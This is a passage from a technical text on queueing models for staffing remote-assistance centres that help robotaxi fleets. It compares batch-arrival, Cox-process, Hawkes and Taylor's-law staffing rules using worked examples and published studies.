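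*A nonparametric test for Cox processes* (2016) found overdispersion in calls for Internet assistance at an Israeli bank, where an earlier study had not rejected the Poisson assumption. (A Cox process is a Poisson process whose rate is random.) The paper suggests that weather, or facts the bank knew, such as the number of new accounts, might explain some of the excess variation. Some clustering that looks random may therefore be predictable with better information.

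*Multifactor Poisson and Gamma-Poisson Models for Call Center Arrival Times*, however, found that calls to a real centre fitted a Poisson process with a changing rate reasonably well. *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?* statistically tested arrivals at a bank's call centre and at hospital emergency departments, and Zhang and colleagues cite it in support of the Poisson model.

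The conflict is partly due to the kind of test. The test of bank and hospital arrivals uses the fact that, once the number of Poisson arrivals in a short interval is known, each is equally likely to have come at any moment in it. The test can detect bunching within an interval, but because it takes the number of calls as given, it can't detect that some days have far more calls than others. A day with 30% more calls than usual would pass if their timing looked random. Passing therefore supports independence over seconds and minutes, but the index of dispersion across days can still be well above 1. A planner who sets the roster in advance needs to know about both the bunching and the variation between days.

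It is uncertain how far these results apply to vehicles. Bank customers mostly decide for themselves when to call, whereas vehicles in a fleet run the same software and often drive the same streets. Their requests are therefore probably no closer to independent than customers' calls, but measuring the size of the effect requires a log of the fleet's requests.

### Rare events missing from the log

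The test's main weakness is that it can detect only causes that operated while the log was running. If mass stalls occur at random twice a year on average, a 90-day log has a 61% chance of containing none. At 12 stalls a year, the chance is still about 5%. An index of 1 from three months of data therefore shows that requests are independent on ordinary days, but gives very little information about how often the whole fleet might stop.

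Logs can also leave out a stall that happened. A network outage may first appear as a quiet period, and some requests may never arrive if people on the street move the vehicles before the connection returns. Analysts may also delete the day of the stall as an outlier, for much the same reason they leave out public holidays.

Including the stall doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a 90-day log of otherwise independent requests contains one two-minute window in which all 1,500 vehicles call. That window exceeds its expected count by 1,450, but the log has 64,800 windows, so the variance rises by only about 32 (1,450²/64,800). The index rises from 1 to 1.65, and the general rule gives 72 supervisors instead of 67. The five extra supervisors would have little to do on ordinary days and would barely help with 1,500 vehicles waiting.

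A pairwise correlation has the same defect. A value of 0.003 over a year could come from a load that constantly drifts, usually between about 35 and 65, or from vehicles that are independent except that they all stop together once a year for 54 minutes. The general rule gives 88 supervisors in both cases. That is sensible for the drifting load, but in the second case it is far too few during the 54 minutes and too many for the rest of the year.

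Operators should therefore run the test with and without exceptional days, and list the events they removed. They can use the result for ordinary days to set the regular roster. To plan for mass stalls, they need to know how many vehicles could stop at once and how quickly those vehicles must move again, neither of which they can calculate from a variance.

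## Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

A batch is a group of requests that reach the centre at the same instant. Several robotaxis may call together when a network connection returns or the traffic light they are all waiting at goes dark. In the batch-arrival queue, batches arrive independently of one another, as single requests do in the Erlang C model. Supervisors handle each request separately, in order of arrival.

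### The peakedness of a batch

Peakedness, the variance-to-mean ratio of open requests with unlimited supervisors, has a simple formula if every batch contains b requests and handling times are exponential. The derivation follows a batch as it shrinks. While j of its requests are open, any of the j may finish next, so the batch stays at that size for h/j on average. Batches arrive at rate λ/b. By Little's law, the average number of batches with exactly j open requests is therefore

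(λ/b) × (h/j) = a/(b × j).

Daw and Pender (2018), in *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals*, study this model and represent the number of open requests as a sum of such groups. The number of groups of each size is an independent Poisson variable, so its variance equals its mean. A group with j open requests adds j to the total, which multiplies its mean by j and its variance by j²:

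mean = Σ j × a/(b × j) = a

variance = Σ j² × a/(b × j) = (a/b) × (1 + 2 + … + b) = a × (b + 1)/2

Both sums run from j = 1 to b. Peakedness is therefore z = (b + 1)/2.

If the example fleet still sends 25 requests a minute, but in batches of ten, the load stays at 50 and peakedness rises from 1 to 5.5. The general staffing rule gives 50 + 2.33 × √(5.5 × 50) = 88.6, or 89 supervisors instead of 67.

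Simultaneous groups of three requests had a peakedness of 3 in the earlier comparison of logs, but this formula gives 2 because it assumes exponential handling times. In the earlier comparison, every request took exactly two minutes, so all three supervisors stayed busy until the same moment. With exponential times, they become free one at a time.

When batch sizes vary, b gives way to a ratio of averages. If B is the size of a batch,

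z = (mean of B² / mean of B + 1)/2.

The ratio is the average size of the batch to which a randomly chosen request belongs. It exceeds the average batch size because each large batch contributes more requests. Suppose one batch in 1,000 contains 100 requests and the rest contain one each. The average batch size is 1.1, but the mean of B² is 11.0, so the ratio is 10 and peakedness is again 5.5. A 100-request batch every 44 minutes raises the variance as much as putting every request into a batch of ten.

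An operator that estimates peakedness from the average batch size would miss almost all of this. Batch sizes may also differ between night and rush hour. Daw, Fralix and Pender (2020) analyse queues whose batch-size distribution changes over time in *Non-Stationary Queues with Batch Arrivals*, again assuming unlimited supervisors.

### An exact calculation

When requests arrive in batches, the number of open requests rises in jumps but falls one at a time, so high counts are more common than the normal distribution behind the general rule implies. The rule therefore recommends too few supervisors, and the shortfall grows when requests come in fewer, larger batches.

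A spreadsheet can do the exact calculation. In the long run, the number of open requests must rise past any level k as often as it falls back. It rises past k when a batch arrives and between k − b and k − 1 requests are open. It falls from k to k − 1 when one of the open requests ends, which happens at rate k/h as long as k is no greater than m. If P_k is the share of time with k requests open, balancing the two gives

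P_k = (a/b) × (P_(k−1) + P_(k−2) + … + P_(k−b)) / k,

where any P with a negative index is zero. If batch sizes vary, the planner multiplies each P_(k−j) by the chance that a batch contains at least j requests, and divides a by the mean batch size instead of b.

The calculation starts from P_0 = 1 and can stop at k = m − 1. The planner then computes T, the average number of open requests while at least one supervisor is free, by dividing the sum of k × P_k by the sum of P_k. The number of busy supervisors averages a over all time. It is m when everyone is busy and averages T otherwise, so

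share of time with everyone busy = (a − T)/(m − T).

With batches of ten and 96 supervisors, T is 49.59 and the share is 0.41/46.41, or 0.9%. With 95 supervisors, the share is just over 1%. The table compares this calculation with the two approximations for a target of 1% and a load of 50.

| Batch size | Batches a minute | Peakedness | General rule | Rescaled Erlang C | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
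| 1 | 25 | 1 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 79 | 83 | 83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 89 | 97 | 96 |
| 25 | 1 | 13 | 110 | 127 | 124 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 134 | 167 | 160 |

Rescaled Erlang C, the version of Hayward's method for queues, is much more accurate than the general rule and errs slightly toward too many supervisors, so it is a good choice when batches are roughly equal in size.

Both approximations can give too few supervisors when single requests are mixed with rare large batches. In the example with one batch of 100 every 44 minutes, peakedness is 5.5, so the general rule again gives 89 supervisors. But each large batch raises the number of open requests to about 150, and 89 people need around three minutes to clear the excess. All 89 would be busy at once about 6.5% of the time. Meeting the 1% target takes roughly 130 supervisors, a third more than for equal batches with the same peakedness.

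*How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) shows by simulation that, for equal batches, one simple staffing rule gives too few supervisors and another gives too many. The first ignores the batches and puts the total request rate into the usual formula. For batches of ten, this gives 68 supervisors, who would all be busy at once 21% of the time. The second works out the staff needed for one request per batch and multiplies by the batch size. A load of 5 needs 12 supervisors, so this gives 120, which is 24 too many. The second rule overstaffs because it in effect splits the centre into ten separate ones and loses the benefit of pooling.

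### When part of a batch waits

When requests arrive in batches, the share of time that all supervisors are busy is the probability that the whole batch waits. It is no longer the probability that a single request waits, because a batch can outnumber the free supervisors. If three supervisors are free when ten requests arrive, three vehicles get help at once and seven wait.

When the example fleet has 96 supervisors and requests arrive in batches of ten, every request waits in 0.9% of batches, and at least one waits in 2.4%. Overall, 1.5% of requests wait. An operator that wants requests to wait in no more than 1% of batches needs 104 supervisors.

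As batches get larger, the gap widens between how often an entire batch waits and how often at least one request in it waits. With 160 supervisors and batches of 50 requests, the entire batch waits about 1% of the time, but at least one request waits about 7% of the time. If a batch is larger than the staff, at least one request always waits.

Daw and colleagues set a target for the chance that every request in a batch waits, which is the most lenient standard. They argue that even this standard is demanding enough to show the effect of batches, and that much of their analysis applies to stricter ones. The share of requests that wait is more relevant to an operator answerable for each stranded vehicle. The length of the wait also matters. Most of these waits would be short, because when 96 supervisors are all busy with two-minute requests, one becomes free every 1.25 seconds on average.

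### Very large batches and storage processes

In *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (*Management Science*, 2025), the same three researchers, Daw, Hampshire and Pender, asked how the required staff changes as batches become very large.

In a large batch, individual handling times average out. When ten requests are receiving help, it is hard to predict how many will finish in the next minute, but when 1,000 are, with a mean handling time of two minutes, close to 39% will finish. The remaining randomness comes from when the batches arrive and how large they are.

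It then makes sense to measure the queue in batches, by dividing the number of open requests by the batch size. As batches grow, this quantity approaches a level that jumps when a batch arrives and drains smoothly until the next one. Mathematicians call this a storage process and have used it to model reservoirs that fill suddenly when it rains.

Let the centre have c supervisors for every request in a batch, so that m = c × b. With exponential handling times, the level drains in two ways:

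- Above c, every supervisor is busy and the level falls at the constant rate c/h.
- Below c, every open request has a supervisor. The level falls at a rate equal to itself divided by h, so it decays exponentially.

With unlimited supervisors, only the exponential decay remains, and the level is known as shot noise. Daw and colleagues prove both limits for general handling-time distributions and for batches whose arrival times may be correlated or vary over the day. They note that in this limit the level has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

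To find the number of staff needed, a planner chooses the smallest c for which the level is above c no more than the target share of the time, then multiplies c by b. The planner can find c by simulating the level, which requires only the time and size of each batch, whereas simulating the queue itself would require a handling time for every request. If batches arrive independently and handling times are exponential, the formula (a − T)/(m − T) also works, with every quantity measured in batches. Daw and colleagues approximate T by a sum of exponential functions.

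Suppose a batch arrives every two minutes on average, which is also the mean handling time. The load is then one batch, and the 1% target gives c = 3.16. Batches of 50 would therefore need 158 supervisors, close to the exact figure of 160. They would be busy only 31% of the time. Daw and colleagues describe this combination of low utilisation and appreciable waiting as characteristic of large batches. An operator that watches only average utilisation might think it could safely cut staff.

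### Larger batches with more work, and with the same work

In the storage limit, c doesn't depend on the batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore doubles the required staff, and Daw and colleagues conclude that there is no economy of scale as batches grow. Their batches grow while the time between them stays the same, so the total number of requests also grows, and the result doesn't show the effect of clustering alone.

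If the total stays fixed, larger batches must come less often. The load doesn't change, and peakedness is about half the batch size. Safety staffing, β√(z × a), then grows roughly with the square root of the batch size. The general rule shows the difference for the example fleet:

| Case | Batch size | Batches a minute | Load | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2.5 | 50 | 89 |
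| Twice the size, same frequency | 20 | 2.5 | 100 | 176 |
| Twice the size, same total work | 20 | 1.25 | 50 | 104 |

Doubling the work almost doubles the staff needed, while grouping the same work into larger batches increases the staff by 17%. The square-root relation is approximate and becomes less reliable as batches get rarer, for the same reason that the general rule falls short in the exact comparison.

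Both the size and the frequency of batches may grow as a company expands. Daw and colleagues describe this case with a number ν between 0 and 1, where batch size grows as the load to the power ν and batch frequency accounts for the rest of the growth in load. Peakedness then also grows as the load to the power ν, so safety staffing grows as the load to the power (1 + ν)/2.

At ν = 0, batch size stays constant as load grows, and the ordinary square-root rule applies with a larger multiplier. Doubling the load then raises safety staffing by 41%. The same doubling raises it by 68% at ν = 0.5 and by 100% at ν = 1. Economies of scale remain for any ν below 1, but they are weaker than with single requests.

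For ν strictly between 0 and 1, Daw and colleagues also prove that the chance of finding everyone busy approaches Halfin and Whitt's limit if the safety margin accounts for batches. In their simulations with an arrival rate of 100,000, this chance came close to the limit from above for ν up to 0.6. At ν = 0.8, it was far from the limit even in a system that large. For a centre with 50 or 100 people, the exact recursion is safer than the limit.

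### Batches made by one vehicle

In this research, a batch consists of the many tasks created by a single vehicle's request for help, rather than requests from many vehicles stopping together. Under a proposed method called look-ahead assistance, when a vehicle meets something it can't handle, software simulates many situations that might arise in the next moments. Different people decide what the vehicle should do in each situation, so that an answer is ready whichever one occurs. Several people may judge the same situation, because their combined answer is more reliable.

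According to Daw and colleagues, earlier drafts of the paper dealt only with remote supervision of autonomous vehicles. Those drafts contain calculations for taxi fleets and whole metropolitan areas.

The taxi calculations assume that each vehicle drives 70,000 miles a year and requests help once every 5,205 miles, which was Cruise's disengagement rate in San Francisco in 2018. Each task takes a minute on average, and the target is for all supervisors to be busy at once no more than 0.1% of the time. The average batch sizes tested were 100, 250 and 500 requests. Even with batches averaging 500 requests, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed at most one supervisor per taxi, and larger fleets needed fewer per taxi.

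That saving is small because the batches are so large. In the busier half of the day, the 1,000 taxis would together make only about two requests an hour, each with 500 one-minute tasks. This work would keep about 16 people busy on average, but the centre would need close to 1,000 on duty.

For the metropolitan areas, the draft assumes that every vehicle drives itself and makes one request per 11,154 miles, Waymo's 2018 rate. It divides the number of supervisors needed in the busiest hour by the batch size, so a ratio of 27.1 means 2,710 supervisors if each request creates 100 tasks. The last column is a check using the normal approximation, which the draft also describes.

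| Area | Ratio, chance that all of a batch waits | Ratio, chance that some waits | Load in batches | Ratio from the normal approximation, all waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 27.1 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 34.3 |
| Los Angeles | 21.5 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 27.5 |
| Minneapolis | 11.7 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| Phoenix | 10.9 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 14.1 |

The ratios rise more slowly than traffic, as expected from pooling, but they appear too low for a target of 0.1%. In New York, the level has a standard deviation of √(23.7/2) = 3.4 batches, so 27.1 is only one standard deviation above the mean. With that many supervisors, all of them would be busy at once about a fifth of the time. The ratios are useful for comparing staffing between areas, but not for setting staff levels. The disengagement rates are also far below any plausible rate of requests for advice, as they were in Goodall's estimate.

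The journal version uses a different example, contact tracing in New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic. Daw and colleagues found significant benefits from the agency's decision to employ more staff than national guidelines recommended, and found that it might have done better still by changing the pattern in which cases reached it. A robotaxi operator can do something similar with the requests it schedules itself. If the software schedules ten cabin checks at once, spreading them over a few minutes removes the batch without adding supervisors.

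Much of the theory also applies to vehicles that stop together, because the formulas don't depend on why requests coincide. Ten vehicles with one request each put the same load on the centre as one vehicle with ten tasks, if the handling times are the same. Nearly simultaneous requests can be treated as a batch too, such as ten calls that arrive within a few seconds and take two minutes each to handle. Daw and colleagues support this by modelling short bursts and showing that the distribution of a burst's size stays the same as the burst becomes instantaneous.

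The batch sizes in look-ahead assistance don't apply to vehicles stopped at a dark junction. In look-ahead assistance, the designer chooses how many situations to simulate and can reduce the number if staff is short. The number of vehicles at a dark junction depends on traffic and on how the company has spread its fleet, and it may grow as the fleet does. Waymo and Motional also describe one supervisor answering each request, so for them a single stuck vehicle creates a batch of one.

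### Handling times that are alike within a batch

So far, we have assumed that handling times within a batch are independent, but vehicles stopped by the same problem may need help for similar lengths of time. If one takes five minutes to guide around a flooded street, the others probably will too. This similarity alone raises peakedness but not the load.

The effect depends on how long two requests from the same batch are open together. With unlimited supervisors, this is the shorter of their two handling times. If s is the average of that shorter time, peakedness is

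z = 1 + (b − 1) × s/h.

If handling times are independent and exponential, s is half the mean handling time and the formula reduces to (b + 1)/2. If all requests in a batch take the same time, s equals h and peakedness is b. Hayward's method assumes this second case, in which each call occupies several servers and releases them together.

When the example fleet's requests arrive in batches of ten, peakedness would rise from 5.5 to 10 if all requests in a batch took the same time to handle. The general rule then gives 103 supervisors instead of 89, and rescaled Erlang C gives 115 instead of 97. If the handling times of any two requests in a batch are the same with probability one half and otherwise independent, peakedness is 7.75 and the general rule gives 96 supervisors.

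An operator can estimate s from its log by pairing requests from the same batch and averaging the shorter handling time of each pair. Pang and Whitt, in *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, analyse the effect for large systems and let the batch arrival rate vary over time.

The queue depends on how handling times within a batch are related, as well as on how strongly. Daw and colleagues simulated batches in which each handling time had some probability of being copied and was otherwise independent. They tested copying the first handling time in the batch, the previous one, and the average of all earlier ones. Copying the previous one changed the path of the queue least. With a copying probability of 0.9, this breaks the batch into runs of about ten equal times, and in a batch of 1,000 the differences between runs largely average out. Copying the first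 handling time has a stronger effect because most of the batch then shares that time, so a large group finishes at the same moment.

Requests that share a cause probably resemble this stronger case, since the cause sets the handling time for all of them. The cause may also make them take longer than usual to handle, which raises the load. If half of the fleet's requests came in batches and took three minutes instead of two, the load would rise from 50 to 62.5 before any allowance for clustering. The load can also fall if one answer serves several vehicles, as when a supervisor marks a junction as closed for all ten cars at once and so handles ten requests as one.

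## Staffing for bursts and for an uncertain request rate

Heavy rain can double the number of requests for an hour without any two vehicles calling at the same instant. The batch formulas don't cover such a burst. Bursts arise mainly when an outside condition raises the request rate of many vehicles together, or when one request makes others more likely, for example because a stopped robotaxi blocks the one behind it.

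### When an outside condition moves the rate

In a Cox process, weather or traffic sets a random request rate Λ(t), and the vehicles then call for help independently at that rate. Their requests are correlated only because the vehicles face the same conditions.

With unlimited supervisors, a request that arrived u minutes ago is still open with probability P(S > u), where S is its handling time. Given the past rate, the number of open requests therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean

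R = ∫ Λ(t − u) × P(S > u) du.

*Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* uses this fact to split the variance into two parts. Poisson variation around R contributes a, the offered load, and the variation of R itself adds Var(R). Peakedness is therefore

z = 1 + Var(R)/a.

Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of c times its mean, and the correlation between the rate now and the rate u minutes later is e^(−u/T). T then measures how long a busy spell lasts. With exponential handling times,

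Var(R) = λ²c² ∬ e^(−u/h) e^(−v/h) e^(−|u−v|/T) du dv = a²c² × T/(T + h),

so z = 1 + a × c² × T/(T + h).

The example fleet has two-minute requests, a load of 50 and a request rate that varies by 30%. For this fleet, the general staffing rule a + β√(z × a) gives 70 supervisors if T is 12 seconds, 86 if it is ten minutes and 89 if it is an hour or more. Very short fluctuations average out while a supervisor handles a single request. Once busy spells last much longer than a request, lengthening them further hardly changes peakedness, though each bad period lasts longer.

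In a Markov-modulated Poisson process, the request rate jumps between a few fixed levels at random times. Suppose the fleet sends 20 requests a minute in dry weather and 45 in rain, with dry spells averaging four hours and wet spells one hour. The mean rate is still 25 a minute, and its standard deviation is 10, so c is 0.4. The correlation decays at a rate equal to the sum of the two switching rates, 1/240 + 1/60 per minute, so T is 48 minutes. Peakedness is then 8.7, and the general rule gives 99 supervisors.

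That is too few, because in rain the load is 90, and with 99 supervisors Erlang C gives a 26% chance of waiting. Rain accounts for 36% of all requests, so about 9% of requests wait instead of 1%. The general rule fails here because it assumes the load is normally distributed, while this load is near either 40 or 90. An operator whose fleet has a few distinct conditions should calculate each one separately. Keeping the overall share of waiting requests below 1% takes 110 supervisors around the clock. If the operator can foresee the rain and call people in, it needs 57 in dry weather and 114 in wet weather, an average of 68, which is as many as a fleet of independent vehicles needs.

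The general rule is better suited to rates that drift gradually. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* applies it to a hospital emergency department in Israel with about 325 patients a day, who stayed 109 minutes on average. The model multiplies the usual rate for each hour by a random "busyness factor", which partly carries over from earlier hours. With the values fitted to Sundays, the factor has a standard deviation of about 12%.

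In simulations, the rule kept the delay probability fairly steady for most of the day, though above target. Around noon it reached about twice the target, because arrivals were rising steeply and a backlog formed. Moving some staff from hours of falling variance to hours of rising variance made delays steadier and changed the daily staff total by only two or three. A robotaxi centre could face the same problem at the start of the morning rush, even if its staffing looks adequate for each hour on its own.

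### When one request triggers another

The statistician A. G. Hawkes introduced a model of self-exciting events in 1971. Its intensity, the request rate at time t given everything that has happened so far, is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ g(t − tᵢ).

Here λ₀ is the rate of requests that arise by themselves, and the sum runs over all earlier requests, made at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by an amount g that fades with time. The area under g, written η, is the average number of requests that one request triggers directly.

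Gao and Zhu (2016), in *Functional central limit theorems for stationary Hawkes processes*, use an equivalent description in which requests form families. Each original request triggers a Poisson number of others with mean η, and each of those triggers more in the same way. The mean family size M satisfies M = 1 + η × M, so M = 1/(1 − η). The total request rate is λ₀/(1 − η), and it stays finite only if η is below 1.

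If triggered requests follow within seconds, a family is in effect a batch. The batch formula needs the mean squared family size. A family of size B consists of one request plus a Poisson number of smaller families with the same distribution, so its variance is V = η × (V + M²). Solving this gives V = ηM³, and the mean of B² is V + M² = M³. The ratio of the mean of B² to the mean of B is therefore M², and

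z = (M² + 1)/2.

If each request triggers 0.5 others on average, M is 2 and peakedness is 2.5. With the load held at 50, half of the 25 requests a minute are original and half are triggered by other requests. The general rule gives 50 + 2.33 × √(2.5 × 50), or about 76 supervisors, compared with 67 for independent requests. Rescaled Erlang C, the more cautious method, gives 80.

Slower triggering spreads a family out, so that fewer of its requests are open together. If the triggering effect fades exponentially and the average delay is τ, Gao and Zhu's variance formula gives

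z = 1 + η(2 − η) / (2(1 − η)(1 − η + τ/h)).

| Requests triggered by each request | Mean family size | Peakedness, triggered within seconds | Peakedness, 2-minute delay | Peakedness, 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

Counts over long periods don't reveal this difference. When η is 0.5, the index of dispersion approaches 4 as the counting window grows, regardless of the delay, even though peakedness may be barely above 1.

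Gao and Zhu prove that the number of open requests is close to normally distributed when the rate of original requests is high. This approximation matched a simulation well even at a load of about 40, with η at 0.5 and a triggering delay equal to the handling time. It becomes less reliable as η approaches 1. *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (2017) studies this limit and finds a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a normal one, so the general rule would give too few supervisors.

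These results assume an unlimited number of supervisors. Exact formulas for a limited number are hard to derive. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) instead develops a numerical method that learns the staffing level from data.

The standard model also leaves out a feedback that could matter more than peakedness when streets are blocked. A stopped vehicle keeps blocking others while it waits for help, and they then request help too. Suppose it triggers 0.25 requests per minute while stopped. With immediate help, it is stopped for two minutes and triggers 0.5 requests. If it first waits a minute for a supervisor, it triggers 0.75, and the average family grows from two requests to four. The same 12.5 original requests a minute then produce a load of 100 instead of 50, far more than 76 supervisors can handle. An operator with this kind of clustering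 has good reason to answer blocking vehicles first.

### A rate known only up to a random factor

The rate can also be wrong for a whole day, or for as long as a software version is in use. The simplest model multiplies the expected rate by a random factor G with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of c. Given G, the number of open requests is Poisson with mean a × G. Its variance is therefore

variance = a + a² × c²,

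and the staffing rule becomes

m ≈ a + β√(a + a²c²).

At small loads the first term under the root dominates, so the formula is close to the square-root rule. At large loads the second term dominates, and the formula approaches a × (1 + βc). Safety staffing then grows in proportion to the load, which is why the formula is called the linear safety rule.

If c is 30%, the variance at a load of 50 is 50 + 2,500 × 0.09 = 275, and the fleet needs about 89 supervisors. At a load of 500, the variance is 23,000, and the fleet needs about 853. The number of vehicles per supervisor rises only from 16.9 to 17.6 as the fleet grows tenfold. Its limit for very large fleets is about 17.7, compared with 30 when requests are independent.

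If the factor lasts all day, a delay probability of 1% in this model means that delays are concentrated on a few days instead of being scattered through the year. At a load of 500, the work exceeds the capacity of 853 supervisors when the factor is above 1.71. With a normally distributed factor, this happens on about three days a year, and on those days the queue keeps growing until the operator finds more staff or removes vehicles.

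Some uncertainty about the rate comes only from a lack of data. If a pilot in a new city produces 100 independent requests, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 10%. Treating this error as a random factor in the rate raises the staff needed at a load of 50 from 67 to 71. After 10,000 requests, the error is 1% and its effect on staffing disappears. But more data won't remove variation caused by rain or traffic. Hong and colleagues use this distinction to explain why an operator with years of records may still need far more staff than the square-root rule gives.

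The spread c is itself an estimate. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) adapts the square-root rule to overdispersed demand, and in its numerical experiments the approximations were robust to errors in the estimated parameters. It leaves correlation between successive periods to future work, so its results are less reassuring for conditions that last all day.

### Pooling under local and shared causes

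A fleet with a load of 50 needs 89 supervisors whether its requests arrive in batches of ten or its request rate varies by 30%, because peakedness is 5.5 in both cases. The two staffing requirements diverge as the fleet grows. The table gives approximate staffing for a 1% target, calculated from the general rule.

| Source of clustering | Staff at load 50 | Staff at load 500 | Margin over the load at 500 |
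|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 552 | 10% |
| Each request quickly triggers 0.5 others | 76 | 582 | 16% |
| Batches of ten | 89 | 622 | 24% |
| Rate varies by 30% | 89 | 853 | 71% |
| Batches that grow from 10 to 100 with the fleet | 89 | 870 | 74% |

When batches stay at ten requests, a larger fleet has more of them, and their random timing averages out. This would be the case if a junction stops at most ten cars and the company expands to new junctions. Batches that grow with the fleet, such as those from a server fault that stops a fixed share of all vehicles, don't average out in this way.

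The same difference determines how much a company gains by sharing one centre among ten cities. If each city has a load of 50 and a rate that varies by 30%, separate centres need 890 supervisors in total. If the cities' rates vary independently, the variances add up to 10 × 275 = 2,750, and a shared centre needs 622 supervisors, a saving of 268. If the same factor moves all ten rates together, the shared centre needs 853, a saving of 37.

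Real fleets probably fall between these extremes. If half the variance of each city's factor comes from a shared cause and half from local ones, the shared centre needs about 764 supervisors. Pooling therefore helps little when a faulty map or software update reaches every vehicle. Releasing updates to one city at a time keeps such faults local, which may be cheaper than hiring enough supervisors to handle them in every city at once.

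### Taylor's law and New York's 311 line

Between the square-root rule and the linear rule lies a range of cases in which clustering grows with the request rate, but more slowly than in proportion to it. Hong and colleagues describe them with Taylor's law, a pattern that the ecologist L. R. Taylor found in animal populations in 1961:

variance of the count ∝ (mean of the count)^(1 + α).

Independent requests have α = 0, and a random factor gives α = 1 at high rates. Hong and colleagues measured α for calls to New York City's 311 line, which answers questions about city services. They used the same method as the study of the US bank's call centre, with ten-minute counts from 96 weekdays between July and November 2017. The fit was again close (R² = 0.98), but α was about 0.21, a third of the bank's 0.63.

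To turn this pattern into a staffing rule, Hong and colleagues let the request rate X drift at random around its long-run mean λ:

dX = κ(λ − X) dt + σ√(λ^α × X) dB.

The first term pulls the rate back towards λ at speed κ. The second adds random shocks, scaled by σ, from a Brownian motion B. Because the shocks contain λ^α, a busier centre has relatively larger swings than independent sources would produce. A busy period fades over about 1/κ, whereas a random factor G never fades.

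For exponential handling times with rate μ = 1/h and α above 0, the basic staffing formula is

m = a + β × λ^((1 + α)/2) × √(σ² / (2κμ(μ + κ))).

Safety staffing grows as the load raised to the power (1 + α)/2, which lies between 1/2 (the square-root rule) and 1 (the linear rule). At α = 0.21 the power is about 0.6, so a tenfold increase in load requires about four times the safety staffing. The increase would be 3.2 times under the square-root rule and ten times under the linear rule.

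If the example fleet has a peakedness of 5.5 at a load of 50, and peakedness grows in the same way as the variance-to-mean ratio of call counts, the fleet would need about 655 supervisors at a load of 500 with New York's exponent and about 752 with the bank's. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for a growing fleet, because each exponent comes from comparing quiet and busy hours at a single call centre. Opening a second city may add independent sources of requests, which a busier hour in the same city doesn't. Estimating the exponent for growth requires data from fleets of different sizes, or from the same fleet as it expands.

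### How the rules performed

Like the general staffing rule, the basic formula gives slightly too few supervisors, so Hong and colleagues correct it by simulation. They keep the power (1 + α)/2 but raise the multiplier when too many simulated requests wait and lower it when too few do. The correction takes about ten minutes on a personal computer.

Their first test used requests simulated from their own model, with α at 0.5 and ten-minute handling times. They fitted the competing models to a small centre with 100 requests an hour, then used them to staff larger centres. The table shows the results for a 5% target.

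| Rule | Staff at load 25 | Staff at load 100 | Staff at load 400 | Approximate delay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root, independent requests | 34 | 117 | 433 | 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Square-root, drifting rate | 34 | 118 | 435 | 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Power rule, rate fixed for the whole run | 35 | 125 | 468 | about 25% |
| Linear | 36 | 141 | 564 | 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Power rule, drifting rate, basic | 38 | 137 | 504 | above 5% |
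| Power rule, drifting rate, corrected | 42 | 147 | 532 | 5% |

The comparison gives the last two rules an advantage, because the requests came from the model they are based on and Hong and colleagues gave them the true parameters, while the competing rules used estimates. Still, it shows that a square-root rule that seems to understaff a small centre only slightly can leave half of the requests waiting in a large one. The basic formula falls short at load 25 partly because it omits ordinary Poisson variation, which is negligible only in very large centres. Restoring that term raises the staff from 38 to about 40.

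A fairer test used requests generated by a different model, which other researchers had fitted to data from a Bell Canada call centre. The corrected rule again kept the delay probability near its target for most of the day, while the other rules missed it by a wide margin.

The most demanding test used the New York calls. Hong and colleagues estimated the variability from night-time calls between January and May, then used it to set staffing for the whole day from July to November. They assumed a mean call length of ten minutes because the records don't include call lengths. The corrected rule stayed close to the 5% target for most of the day, even though daytime volumes were far above the night-time volumes used for the estimate. The square-root rules left too many calls waiting. The linear rule gave too few staff at night and too many during the day.

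With a 15% target, the corrected rule overstaffed from 6 to 9 a.m. and understaffed from 4 to 8 p.m., when the average rate changed quickly within each half-hour. Using the lowest ten-minute rate in the morning and the highest in the evening largely fixed both errors. But Hong and colleagues chose those hours after seeing the errors, so this result is not an independent test of the fix.

They also compared how well the models fitted the January-to-May calls, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Their model scored only 19 points better than the drifting-rate model without Taylor's law, but more than 19,000 points better than the best model with a fixed random rate. Letting busy periods fade mattered much more for describing these calls than getting the exponent right. The exponent matters when a planner uses data from a small operation to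 staff a much larger one.

### When the square-root rule survives

Sun and Liu (2021) also studied a drifting, overdispersed request rate, yet reached a square-root rule. According to *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals*, they found that such a rule can still meet a target delay probability in large systems if the planner adjusts it for the degree of overdispersion. Their model is the case α = 0 in the equation above. Peakedness is then

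z = 1 + σ²/(2κ(μ + κ)),

which doesn't depend on the load. Overdispersion makes the square-root term larger without changing how it grows.

The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of growth. With α = 0, adding independent drifting rates that share the same κ and σ gives another rate of the same type. This suits a company that expands to cities with unrelated weather and traffic. An α above 0 means some causes affect more vehicles as the fleet grows. When causes are local, a planner can therefore use the square-root rule with a larger multiplier, but should test whether peakedness stays constant as the fleet expands.

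### Minimising cost instead of fixing a delay target

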